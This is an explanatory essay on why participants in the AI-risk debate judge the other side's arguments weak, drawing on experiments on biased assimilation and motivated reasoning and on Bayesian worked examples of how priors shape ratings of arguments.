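# Why people who disagree about AI find each other's arguments weak and their own sound

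## What is the pattern, and what would explain it?

People who build, study and write about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how soon AI systems will match or exceed humans at most mental work, and about how much harm those systems will do. The concerned side expects powerful AI soon or grave harm from it, while the sceptical side expects slower change or much less harm. A person can be concerned about one question and sceptical about the other, for instance by expecting rapid progress but little danger. Both sides include people who know the technology well, yet members of each often say the other has only weak arguments.

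Asymmetric assessment is one possible reading of those reports: a person judges arguments for their own view sound and arguments of similar quality against it weak. The similar quality matters because someone who finds one argument good and another bad may be right about both. A complaint about the other side's arguments therefore does not by itself show that the person making it used two standards.

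### Two texts from 2025 and their critics

Two long accounts of the future of AI appeared in 2025, and much of the debate now refers back to them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company that uses AI agents to speed up its own AI research. During 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which humanity dies out, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. When it was published, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI roughly as general as human intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

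Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its transformative effects to take decades, because firms, laws and habits must change before a new method alters how people work. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They consider the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent.

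Writers on each side have judged the other side's case weak. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The three critics wrote that one would expect a book with that title to be full of evidence, but they did not find it so. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, calls each assumption behind such warnings "fatally flawed".

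The concerned side is no gentler. Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* writers, replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) to four of the psychologist's arguments against superintelligence. By Alexander's account, Pinker thought he had been contributing reasonable arguments all along. Alexander wished instead to read Pinker's public writing back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes the lasting popularity of their essay mainly to people's wish that it were true, a wish the writer admits to sharing.

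Remarks like these are easy to collect, but they are poor evidence of how most people judge opposing arguments. People who find the opposing case respectable have less reason to write about it than people who think it is weak, and scornful remarks get more attention than respectful ones.

In Vox's *“AI will kill everyone” is not an argument. It’s a worldview*, the journalist Sigal Samuel (2025) described reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book alongside what she called the "normalist" case, that AI is a normal technology to which society can adapt. Each persuaded her while she was reading it. Samuel trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to weigh an argument against its counterargument and say which is stronger, but here she could not keep both in view. She compared the experience to the drawing that looks like a rabbit one moment and a duck the next. She concluded that the two cases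 were worldviews, each with its own assumptions, values, and ways of interpreting evidence and making predictions, and that the parts of each worldview support one another so closely that a reader may miss a faulty one.

Samuel is a single reader describing her own mind, but her report is still useful because she belonged to neither camp and found each case compelling in turn. This separates how strong a case feels from any long-standing commitment to it.

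Narayanan and Kapoor, who are parties to the dispute, reached a similar diagnosis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. Their main example is an exchange with Alexander. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events. Alexander objected that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant people with training, data and tools, not unaided biological ability, and that they had explained this earlier in the essay. They warned that you will think "your opponent is clueless" if you separate a statement from its premises and read it through another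 worldview.

This is one side's account of the exchange, and Alexander may disagree with it. But it describes how a sincere reader could attribute a bad argument to a writer who had made a different one. People with different worldviews can still agree on particular points. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the guide, they were preparing a joint statement with the *AI 2027* writers.

A blogger who leans towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view goes further in *On different worldviews*, attributing the difference between the two texts more to worldview than to concrete predictions. This seems overstated, because one group thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, while the other expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025.

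### Three meanings of "a weak argument"

A reader who calls an argument weak may mean that it is badly made, because a premise is false or missing or the conclusion does not follow. The reader may instead mean that the conclusion is improbable, however good the case for it, or that the argument should change a person's belief only a little.

An argument can do well on one of these judgements and badly on another, and this happens more often than one might expect. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, another of the scenario's writers, said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that detail gives people specific hypotheses to work through, even when any particular one is unlikely. A critic who says that events will probably not follow the scenario step by step therefore agrees with Lifland, and has not yet found a fault in the scenario's reasoning.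 An argument can also be well made but deserve little weight. For example, a clear essay that restates facts its reader already knew gives that reader almost no reason to change their mind.

The third judgement needs some probability theory to make it exact. A person's *prior* is the probability they give a claim before they consider a new argument or observation. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule connects the two through odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

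odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives a claim about AI a prior of 10%, then observes something that had a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so odds of 1 to 9 become odds of 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 such situations, the claim is true in 100, and the observation occurs in 60 of them. The claim is false in the other 900, and the observation occurs in 270 of them. The claim is therefore true in 60 of the 330 situations with the observation.

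Now suppose the observation has a probability of 0.6 whether the claim is true or false. It occurs in 60 of the 100 situations where the claim is true and in 540 of the 900 where it is false. Sixty out of 600 is 10%, the same probability the person started with.

Evidence is *diagnostic* when its likelihood ratio is far from 1, in either direction, and *nondiagnostic* when the ratio is close to 1. If the claim was true, the observation was equally probable in both versions of the example. The versions differed only in how probable the observation was if the claim was false. Someone who asks only "is this what I would expect if I were right?" will therefore count nondiagnostic evidence as support.

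Narayanan and Kapoor apply something like this test to news about AI models. They hold that social effects will come slowly even if capabilities advance fast, so they told readers that a disappointing model should not win anyone over to their view and a breakthrough should not put anyone off it. In the terms above, they consider such news nondiagnostic for their claim. Someone who thinks more capable systems would also spread faster will give the same news a likelihood ratio further from 1.

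The arithmetic also shows how two people can misread each other. The person who moved from 10% to 18% gave the observation its full weight and still thinks the claim is probably false, which can look like stubbornness to someone who already believes it. The doubter may say "your argument is weak" to mean "your conclusion is still improbable", but the believer hears an accusation of bad reasoning and, finding no error, suspects bias. Asymmetric assessment in the strict sense concerns the quality of the arguments. The different probabilities the two sides give their conclusions are the disagreement itself, and they don't show that anyone judged an argument unfairly.

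### How well is the pattern documented for AI?

A direct test would give people on both sides the same arguments for and against, and ask them separately how well made each argument is, how probable its conclusion is and how much it changed their view. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022), an early study of reactions to AI arguments, was much narrower. It was a small pilot with about 28 machine-learning researchers, picked at random from people with papers at three large conferences in 2021. The researchers read or watched eight introductory pieces on AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

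A series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first on all three scales. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) from power-seeking AI came last for liking and informativeness, and tied with an essay by Ajeya Cotra for last on agreement. In their comments, the researchers objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence. Gates and Burns noted that people in effective altruism, a movement with many members on the concerned side, like Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces. Their evidence for this was anecdotal, and they did not ask any effective altruists for ratings. If they are right, one group's favourite arguments were at the bottom of another group's list, which looks like half of the pattern.

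The scores do suggest that readers can judge how informative a writer is separately from how much they agree with that writer. The researchers agreed with Cotra less than with two other writers, John Schulman and Stuart Russell, but found all three about equally informative.

The pilot's design limits what anyone can conclude from it. Every participant took the pieces in the same order and could see who had written them, and one of the eight pieces was a talk by Gates. The top two pieces had mean liking scores of 5.7 and 5.4. A reader of the post calculated that if the true means were equal, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 29% of the time. The content of the pieces is a bigger problem. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Gates and Burns's post pointed out that Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers may have liked them because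 they contained little to dispute. Another commenter would have asked participants how much each piece changed their minds. A third proposed swapping the writers' names between the texts to see how much the scores depended on reputation.

Gates and Burns also did not sort the participants into concerned and sceptical, or include a piece that argued the sceptical side. Carlsmith and Cotra could have scored low because researchers marked down an unwelcome conclusion, but low scores are equally likely if the two pieces had real defects or if researchers prefer technical writing to philosophy. The scores are therefore almost no evidence of asymmetric assessment.

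Gates also interviewed 97 AI researchers in 2022 about the future of AI. The questions covered the alignment problem (the difficulty of getting a system to pursue the aims its designers intend) and the argument that a system with almost any goal has an incentive to gain resources and avoid being switched off. According to *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 51% said five to six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is self-reported, and an interview can affect people's beliefs without giving them a high opinion of the arguments. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that AI researchers dismiss such arguments on hearing them.

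None of this work compares how the two sides rate the same arguments. A forecasting study in which concerned and sceptical participants examined each other's reasons comes closer, but it mainly tracked their probability estimates. So there is good evidence that people on both sides call each other's arguments weak, but much less evidence that they would do so if the arguments were equally good.

### Candidate explanations

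Several explanations could all be true at once. Bias may lead people to examine unwelcome arguments more strictly than welcome ones. People may start from different priors, so that the same argument convinces one person and leaves another doubtful, though neither has made a mistake. They may read the evidence differently because they disagree about what each view predicts. A salary, a reputation or loyalty to friends may make one conclusion more comfortable than the other. And many people may know only a poor version of the other side's case. That is probably common among casual followers of the debate, but it fits Alexander or Narayanan and Kapoor less well, since they had read one another at length and still could not agree on what they disagreed about.

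## Do people judge arguments against their own view more harshly?

Psychologists have studied this question for decades, mostly with topics such as capital punishment and gun control. They have repeatedly found *biased assimilation*, which means rating evidence as better when it agrees with one's view. Writers often conflate this with *attitude polarisation*, in which two groups move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Researchers have often looked for polarisation and failed to find it.

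### The capital punishment experiment

Most later work starts from an experiment reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm and consistent views, half of them for capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The two studies used different methods. One method compared murder rates over time, and the other compared places with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so neither side's evidence had the better method overall.

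For each study, the students first read a card that gave only the result. A second card described the method and what critics had found wrong with it. The students then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online. The table gives both sets of ratings for how well each study was done.

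| Who rated the studies | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Lord and colleagues: 24 supporters | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Lord and colleagues: 24 opponents | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Guess and Coppock: 50 supporters | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Guess and Coppock: 68 opponents | −0.6 | 2.3 |

In both experiments, each group rated the study that agreed with it roughly two to three points higher than the other study. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. Opponents in the 1979 experiment scored even the study that agreed with them just below the midpoint, so their preference came from giving the other study a still lower score.

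Supporters and opponents read the same material, so the quality of the studies cannot explain why they had opposite preferences. People disagree about whether rating evidence this way is irrational, since a surprising result can be a reason to suspect the method behind it.

### Where the extra criticism comes from

Lord and colleagues suspected that people accept evidence that supports their view at face value and look for faults only in evidence that doesn't. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, tested this by timing readers and recording their thoughts. In their account, reading an argument automatically brings some related beliefs to mind, and the reader searches memory for material to undermine the argument only if it conflicts with those beliefs. They call this *disconfirmation bias*.

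In the first experiment, 112 undergraduates at the University of Michigan gave their views on 45 statements. Four to six weeks later, 54 of them rated 14 arguments, one on each side of seven issues, each with a single premise and a conclusion. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because courts might sentence innocent people to death. The opposing argument was that it should be kept because an executed person cannot commit another crime.

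The students rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 7. Edwards and Smith told them to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the premise, and warned them that this was different from whether they agreed with the conclusion.

The warning did not remove the effect. On five of the seven issues, students with firm views scored the arguments they disagreed with about half as high as those they agreed with. Across the whole group, the two sides' arguments received similar average scores, 3.53 and 3.57, so the gap was not simply due to one side having better arguments. On the same five issues, students also spent longer reading the arguments they disagreed with.

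In the second part of the session, the students had three minutes per conclusion to write down whatever came to mind. Those who disagreed with a conclusion wrote far more refutations than those who agreed with it, again on the same five issues. Some wrote the same objection two or three times in different words, although the instructions asked for distinct thoughts.

People wrote more in total in these lists when they disagreed with the conclusion, clearly on three issues and less clearly on two more. This helps rule out a simpler explanation, that each person just remembers more material for their own side. If that were all, people would recall about as much whichever conclusion they were looking at.

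The students' views made no significant difference to their strength ratings on the two remaining issues, the execution of murderers under 16 and random blood-alcohol checks on drivers. Edwards and Smith suggested that students knew less about these issues and so had less reason to defend a position. Their second experiment, with 85 students at Brown University, used only the argument about executing the innocent. Supporters of the death penalty again rated it weaker than opponents did. Supporters with strong feelings about the issue rated it lowest, though the evidence that feeling made a difference was statistically marginal.

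Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, thought such one-line arguments were too mild to provoke much bias. They took their arguments from the publications of political parties and pressure groups, and edited them to similar length and difficulty. In two studies, 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. Taber and Lodge repeatedly asked the students to set their feelings aside, and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

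Participants still rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. The effect was large among the third of participants who did best on a 17-question politics quiz, and among those with the strongest attitudes. People in the bottom third on either measure mostly showed little of this effect, with gun control a partial exception. Knowledgeable participants and those with strong attitudes also spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. When participants in the second study listed their thoughts, nearly everything they wrote about those arguments was critical.

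In Taber and Lodge's research, the participants who knew most were the least fair judges of arguments. Taber and Lodge suggest that this is because knowledge supplies material for counterarguments. Their less knowledgeable participants were no more moderate in their opinions, but had less to say against the other side.

Taber and Lodge also let people choose what to read. A computer screen listed 16 arguments only by their source, such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns, and participants could open eight. The researchers had told them where each group stood and had asked them to view the information even-handedly. The most knowledgeable participants still chose 70% to 75% of their arguments from groups they agreed with. An opponent of stricter gun control among them typically opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two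 from the other side.

People can also come to believe that their opponents have only weak arguments because they read fewer of them. Someone who reads two opposing arguments and six from their own side has given the opponents fewer chances to make a good one. They could rate all eight fairly and still get a skewed impression of the two sides.

### Scientists as judges

Scientists have shown this bias too, even though they learn to judge a method separately from its result. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, ran a laboratory experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences, then surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups judged a research report to be of higher quality when it agreed with what they already believed. Among the graduate students, the size of the effect also depended on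 how strongly they held the belief.

The survey concerned the controversy over extrasensory perception, the supposed ability to acquire information without the known senses. According to ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, Koehler built his mailing list from the addresses of parapsychological and sceptical organisations. So besides stating their opinion, many respondents had joined, or at least contacted, an organisation devoted to one side.

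People may judge evidence against their view more harshly even if they don't belong to a camp. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 participants what they believed a study would find before giving them the report. Participants whose belief the report confirmed rated its method more highly and found its results more important and interesting.

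### People's own arguments, presented as someone else's

All of these experiments compare ratings of different arguments or ratings by different people. Neither comparison is ideal, because two arguments may differ in ways that their average ratings don't show, and two people may differ in much more than their opinion on the issue. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, kept both the person and the argument the same. They had people write arguments, then showed each person one of their own as if a stranger had written it.

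They borrowed the method from research on *choice blindness*, people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their answer for another. Some of the same researchers had earlier used sleight of hand to reverse people's answers to a questionnaire about moral issues. More than half of the participants often missed the change and went on to defend the opposite of what they had originally said.

The first of the two reasoning experiments had 237 participants, recruited online in the United States. It went as follows.

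1. Each participant solved five short logic problems. Every problem left one premise unstated and offered five possible conclusions, only one of which was valid. Participants chose a conclusion and wrote down why.
2. The same five problems then came up again. On each, the screen reminded participants of their earlier answer and showed a different answer with an explanation, supposedly from another participant. They could keep their answer or change it.
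3. On four of the problems, the reminder was true. The researchers had written the other explanation themselves. It supported the valid answer if the participant had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if the participant had been right.
4. On the fourth problem in the sequence, the reminder was false. Someone who had answered wrongly now read that they had chosen the valid answer. Someone who had answered correctly read that they had chosen the most common wrong one. The answer they had really given, with the explanation they had really written, appeared as the other participant's.
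5. At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked whether participants had noticed it.

Suppose a participant wrongly chose answer B and wrote two sentences defending it. A few minutes later, she read on the screen that she had chosen C, the valid answer, and that someone else had given those two sentences as reasons for choosing B. If she stayed with C, she was rejecting her own argument.

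Afterwards, 53% of the participants said they had noticed something. Only a third of these could pick out the problem on which it had happened, so the true share was probably lower. Trouche and colleagues excluded everyone who claimed to have noticed. Among the 108 others whose choices they could classify, 60 (56%) rejected their own argument.

Participants were more likely to reject their own argument when it was bad. Of the 64 who had originally been wrong, 42 (66%) rejected their own argument, compared with 18 of the 44 (41%) who had been right. The share of correct answers on the problem rose from 41% to 62%.

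Part of that rise came from the study's design, because the researchers had credited everyone who was wrong with the right answer, and more people had started out wrong than right. If both groups had rejected their own arguments at the same rate of 56%, about 51% of people would have ended up correct without anyone telling good reasoning from bad. The rest of the rise came from the difference in rejection rates, which were 66% among people who had started out wrong and 41% among those who had started out right.

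People might also have done better because they were seeing the problem for the second time. Trouche and colleagues checked this in a second experiment with 174 new participants, who first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. Before the swap, they went through the problems again, wrote an argument for each answer and could change the answer if they wished.

Of the 86 people who later missed the swap, only 19 changed their answer to the critical problem while writing an argument for it. Those who had started with the right answer were about as likely to change as those who had started with a wrong one. When their own arguments appeared to come from someone else, 58% of these people rejected them, including 69% of those with bad arguments and 43% of those with good ones.

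One problem with excluding those who noticed the trick is that it removed many of the better reasoners. In the first experiment, 64% of the participants who had solved the critical problem said they had noticed, against 41% of those who had got it wrong. Discover's article on the experiment pointed out that a sceptic could attribute the results to people paying little attention to the problems or to their own answers. Inattention probably did help the swap to succeed, but people who ignored the arguments would have rejected good and bad ones equally often, and in both experiments participants rejected bad ones more often.

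After the swap, the argument was attributed to a stranger, and it also supported a conclusion that participants thought they had rejected. Trouche and colleagues put more weight on the second change. They call reasoning "selectively lazy", by which they mean that people check an argument superficially if they accept its conclusion, even when the argument is someone else's, and thoroughly if they reject the conclusion. They cite earlier work on logic problems that found the same pattern. People who agreed with a conclusion accepted most arguments for it and hardly distinguished valid from invalid ones, while people who disagreed rejected more of the arguments and were better at telling which were invalid.

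If that pattern holds more widely, people who find the other side's arguments weak and their own sound may be roughly right about the other side's arguments. Their mistake would then be to judge their own arguments sound without having inspected them as closely.

### Mercier and Sperber's explanation

One of the experimenters, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, had already developed a theory that predicts this result. According to the *argumentative theory of reasoning*, which he and Sperber presented in 2011, reasoning works best in discussion, where people try to convince others and decide whether to be convinced themselves. Mercier (2016) describes it as the main challenger to the standard view of reasoning.

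According to the theory, it makes sense for people to produce reasons with little scrutiny but inspect other people's reasons with care. A speaker who wants to persuade can start with whatever reason comes easily. It may be enough, and if it isn't, the listener's objections will show what needs fixing. Working out the best possible argument in advance would often waste effort. Listeners need to be more careful because accepting a bad argument means acquiring a false belief.

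On this account, one-sided and rather weak arguments are a problem only when people reason alone or just with people who agree with them, because then nobody raises objections.

Mercier and Sperber (2019) also use the theory to predict that a speaker's standing affects how much effort a listener puts into understanding the reasons, but not how the listener judges those reasons after making that effort. A competent audience, for example, finds a mathematical proof equally convincing regardless of the presenter's character. Mercier and Sperber report a test in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluations. This supports the view that participants in the swap experiment reacted more to the conclusion than to the supposed stranger.

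The main objection to the theory is that people seem biased when they evaluate others' reasons too. The theory requires listeners who are demanding but can still recognize a good argument. The participants in Edwards and Smith's experiments and in Taber and Lodge's were certainly demanding, but their responses were overwhelmingly refutations, even when they had been told to be fair. They seem to have been defending their position more than trying to find out whether the argument was any good. Even in the swap experiment, about four in ten of the people who had reasoned correctly rejected a valid argument in favour of a wrong answer that they had never chosen.

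Defenders of the theory can answer that strong arguments still persuade people. Trouche and colleagues point to research in which people who hear a good argument for the correct solution to a logic problem are usually convinced by it. But participants can check such a solution within a minute or so, whereas capital punishment has no agreed answer, so nobody can say which of Edwards and Smith's students were too harsh or too lenient. The experiments support the claim that people inspect arguments they disagree with more closely and, on logic problems, more accurately. They don't show whether people are also more accurate on contested public questions. They also don't test the theory's account of what reasoning is for, since people might check their own arguments lightly only because checking is hard work.

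### Biased ratings without polarisation

*At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments, with over 18,000 participants, that tested whether people evaluate otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports their political side. The average correlation was 0.245, and it was similar for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). The effect is dependable, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's evaluations. Critics argued that such experiments may measure rational updating instead of bias, and Ditto's group answered them in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019).

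The evidence for polarisation is much weaker, beginning with the original experiment, in which Lord and colleagues asked students to report how far their own opinions had moved. After reading only the result of the study that found a deterrent effect, supporters and opponents of capital punishment both reported moving towards it, by 1.3 and 0.4 points. After reading only the opposite result, both reported moving away from it, by 0.7 and 0.9 points. The two groups diverged only after they had read about the studies' methods and the criticisms of them. By the end of the session, supporters reported that they had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against.

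Self-reported change is also a doubtful measure. Someone who has just written a paragraph attacking a study may feel surer than before without having changed their opinion. It is more direct to ask for people's opinions before and after, and compare the answers. Guess and Coppock list five earlier groups of researchers who replicated the 1979 experiment, and state that no replication with the direct measure found polarisation. In four studies, one of these groups, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), found substantial biased assimilation, and polarisation in the changes that people reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that some people, but not many, do go from a moderate to a more extreme position after reading mixed evidence. They also warned against counting people who start out neutral and settle on a moderate view as polarised, since these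 people have only worked out what they think.

Guess and Coppock raise a more fundamental problem than the choice of measure, which is that everyone in the 1979 experiment read both studies, so there was no comparison group. Their exact replication, with 118 people, reproduced the old results, including the self-reported polarisation. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against. But the replication was part of a larger experiment that randomly assigned participants to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, so Guess and Coppock could measure the effect of each piece of evidence.

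People moved towards the evidence, whichever side they started on. Each report against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by about half a point on a seven-point scale, while each report in favour raised liberals' belief by about 0.3 points. In a second experiment, on the minimum wage, videos against an increase reduced the hourly wage Democrats favoured by about $1.40, and videos for an increase raised the wage Republicans favoured by about $0.80, after adjustment for their earlier answers and background. These are averages, and some other estimates were close to zero.

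Guess and Coppock tested for *backlash*, in which people's views move away from evidence they dislike. They found almost none across the three experiments. The one exception was in the third experiment, on gun control, among people who said the issue mattered little to them. That effect was statistically weak and disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

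Taber and Lodge's results seem to conflict with this. They measured attitudes directly, before and after each task, and reported polarisation among the most knowledgeable participants and those with strong attitudes. The knowledgeable participants who rated arguments about affirmative action ended up 27% more extreme. But polarisation requires that both groups see the same evidence, and in the task with the hidden arguments, participants chose what to read. They mostly picked their own side and then moved in the direction of what they had read, as Guess and Coppock would expect. The rating task is harder to explain this way, because everybody in it read the same eight arguments. It had no comparison group that read nothing, and some of the effects for gun control were only marginally significant. It is still the best evidence here that well-informed people with strong views can move further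 apart after reading the same balanced set of arguments.

People may rate a study as poor and still become slightly less sure of their own view after reading it. Guess and Coppock, following earlier work by Gerber and Green, point out that a rating of quality does not measure what someone has learned. When each side in a dispute calls the other's arguments weak, those judgments show how people grade the arguments but are a poor guide to whether the arguments have affected them.

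Another possibility is that some kinds of people hardly respond to evidence at all and cluster on one side of a dispute. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, tested three versions of this idea for American politics. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together so that none can choose a method that favours their own view. This team included researchers who had argued that conservatives are more rigid, that the two sides are alike, and that people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates.

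They began by listing 44 ways in which psychologists had measured rigidity. The only one they all accepted was how far people change a belief when they receive evidence for it. They then tested political statements on about 2,000 people to find balanced pairs, such as the claim that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents and the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors. They also chose sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. A moderator who had not published in support of any of the three positions ran the analysis.

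Across the two studies' 6,181 participants, conservatives changed their beliefs less than liberals did, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is too small to notice in conversation. The link between extreme views and belief change was slightly larger, but it was less consistent between the studies. Bowes and colleagues concluded that these results do not justify broad claims about ideology and openness to evidence. Participants judged factual claims, not arguments, so the results are not evidence against bias in how people rate arguments. They do make it less plausible that only one political camp is closed-minded by temperament.

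### From students and gun control to AI specialists

Most of these experiments used American students or people recruited online. They read short texts about well-known political issues, and their answers had no consequences for them. Specialists who argue about AI have often spent years on the subject, and they respond to essays or whole books. There are reasons to expect both more and less bias from them than from these participants.

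Expertise does not obviously protect people from this bias. Koehler found it among practising scientists, and Taber and Lodge found it most clearly among their best-informed participants. However, Taber and Lodge's quiz measured general knowledge of politics, not the ability to assess technical research. Koehler's survey is a closer parallel because it covered parapsychologists and their critics, two communities with their own organisations that disagree about whether there is anything to study. Much of the AI debate is divided in a similar way. But Koehler's scientists were judging research reports, for which there are accepted standards of method. Many arguments about advanced AI concern systems that nobody has built yet, and the two sides do not fully agree on what would count as a good argument. With fewer shared standards, readers' existing opinions may influence their judgements more.

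Other findings suggest a smaller effect. In Edwards and Smith's first experiment, the bias did not appear on the two less familiar issues. People who have only recently heard of an AI argument may also have no position to defend, which would fit the lasting effect reported by many of the AI researchers Gates interviewed. Specialists with a published position are more like the students with strong feelings about the death penalty, and their judgments of each other make up most of the public record.

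The effect, an average correlation of about 0.25, could lead an opponent to rate a fair argument as mediocre, but it is far too small to explain why a careful reader would find nothing of value on the other side. When a specialist reports finding nothing, much of the reason is probably selective reading, different background assumptions or real faults in the arguments.

Of these designs, the argument swap would be the most informative to try on the AI debate, but also the hardest to carry out, because specialists would recognize their own essays at once. A more practical version would give both sides short, unfamiliar arguments with identical reasoning and opposite conclusions. For instance, an extrapolation from past trends could point to rapid progress in one version and slow progress in the other. If readers on both sides accepted the extrapolation only when it supported their view, that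 would be asymmetric assessment in the strict sense. Swapping the authors' names, as one commenter on Gates and Burns's pilot suggested, would probably reveal less. Mercier and Sperber's evidence suggests that people who work through an argument reach much the same verdict whoever wrote it, so the name would mainly affect whether they work through it.

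## Can the asymmetry arise without bias?

A prior opinion can be enough to make a reader rate arguments for her own view as better than arguments against it, even if she wants only the truth and lets each argument change her mind by the right amount. A gap in ratings like the one in the capital punishment experiments is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it seems.

### A fair reader with an opinion

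In a hypothetical world, half of all arguments are sound, meaning that their premises are true and their conclusions follow from them, so their conclusions are also true. Unsound arguments are equally likely to support or oppose the claim in dispute. A reader who already gives that claim a probability of 90% sees what an argument concludes but has not yet examined it. The table sorts 400 such situations.

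| | Sound | Unsound, for the claim | Unsound, against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true (360 situations) | 180, all for the claim | 90 | 90 |
| Claim false (40 situations) | 20, all against the claim | 10 | 10 |

Arguments for the claim appear in 280 situations and are sound in 180 of them, so she should give such an argument a 0.64 probability of being sound. Arguments against the claim appear in 120 situations and are sound in only 20, a probability of 0.17. Someone who began by giving the claim 10% would get the same two figures in reverse. The first reader, the believer, and the second, the doubter, each think the argument for their own side is probably sound and the other probably isn't. The two arguments came from the same mixture of good and bad, so this is asymmetric assessment, but neither reader has made a mistake.

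How far an argument should move them is a separate question. An argument for the claim appears in 270 of the 360 situations where the claim is true, a probability of 0.75, and in 10 of the 40 where it is false, a probability of 0.25, so its likelihood ratio is 3. For an argument against the claim, the two probabilities are swapped and the ratio is 1/3. The doubter's table would have 40 situations in the top row and 360 in the bottom one, but the proportions within each row, and therefore the likelihood ratios, would be the same. The two readers would thus agree on how strongly each argument counts as evidence, even though they disagree about which one is likely to be sound.

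The argument for the claim raises the believer from 90% to 96%, while the argument against it lowers her to 75%. For the doubter, who starts at 10%, the argument for the claim raises him to 25% and the argument against it lowers him to 4%. Both readers move further, in percentage points, in response to the argument they rate as worse. If they hear both arguments, each returns to their starting point, because 3 × 1/3 = 1.

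### Counting the prior twice

The believer runs into trouble if she now compares the two arguments. The one for her side is nearly four times as likely to be sound (0.64 against 0.17), so her side seems to have the better arguments, and she may feel that this should count as further evidence. If she treats the comparison as a likelihood ratio of 3.9, her odds go from 9 to 1 to about 35 to 1, and her belief rises from 90% to about 97%.

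But the arguments she heard were evenly balanced. She rated the one for her side higher only because she already thought the claim was 90% likely. She counts her prior twice by using that rating as further support for the claim.

A doubter who makes the same mistake drops from 10% to about 3%. Both have heard one argument for each side, yet their views have moved further apart, and each cites the weakness of the other side's arguments as the reason. A second balanced pair would take the believer to 99.8%. Discarding the low-rated argument and keeping the other has much the same effect as the first round, since 9 × 3 gives odds of 27 to 1, or 96%.

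The error is larger when most arguments are bad. If only one argument in ten is sound, the likelihood ratio of an argument for the claim falls to about 1.2, so hearing one is weak evidence. The believer now gives both sides' arguments low ratings, but her rating for the argument in favor, 0.17, is almost eight times her rating for the argument against, 0.02. If she mistakes that ratio for evidence, her confidence rises from 90% to nearly 99% after two arguments that should hardly have changed it.

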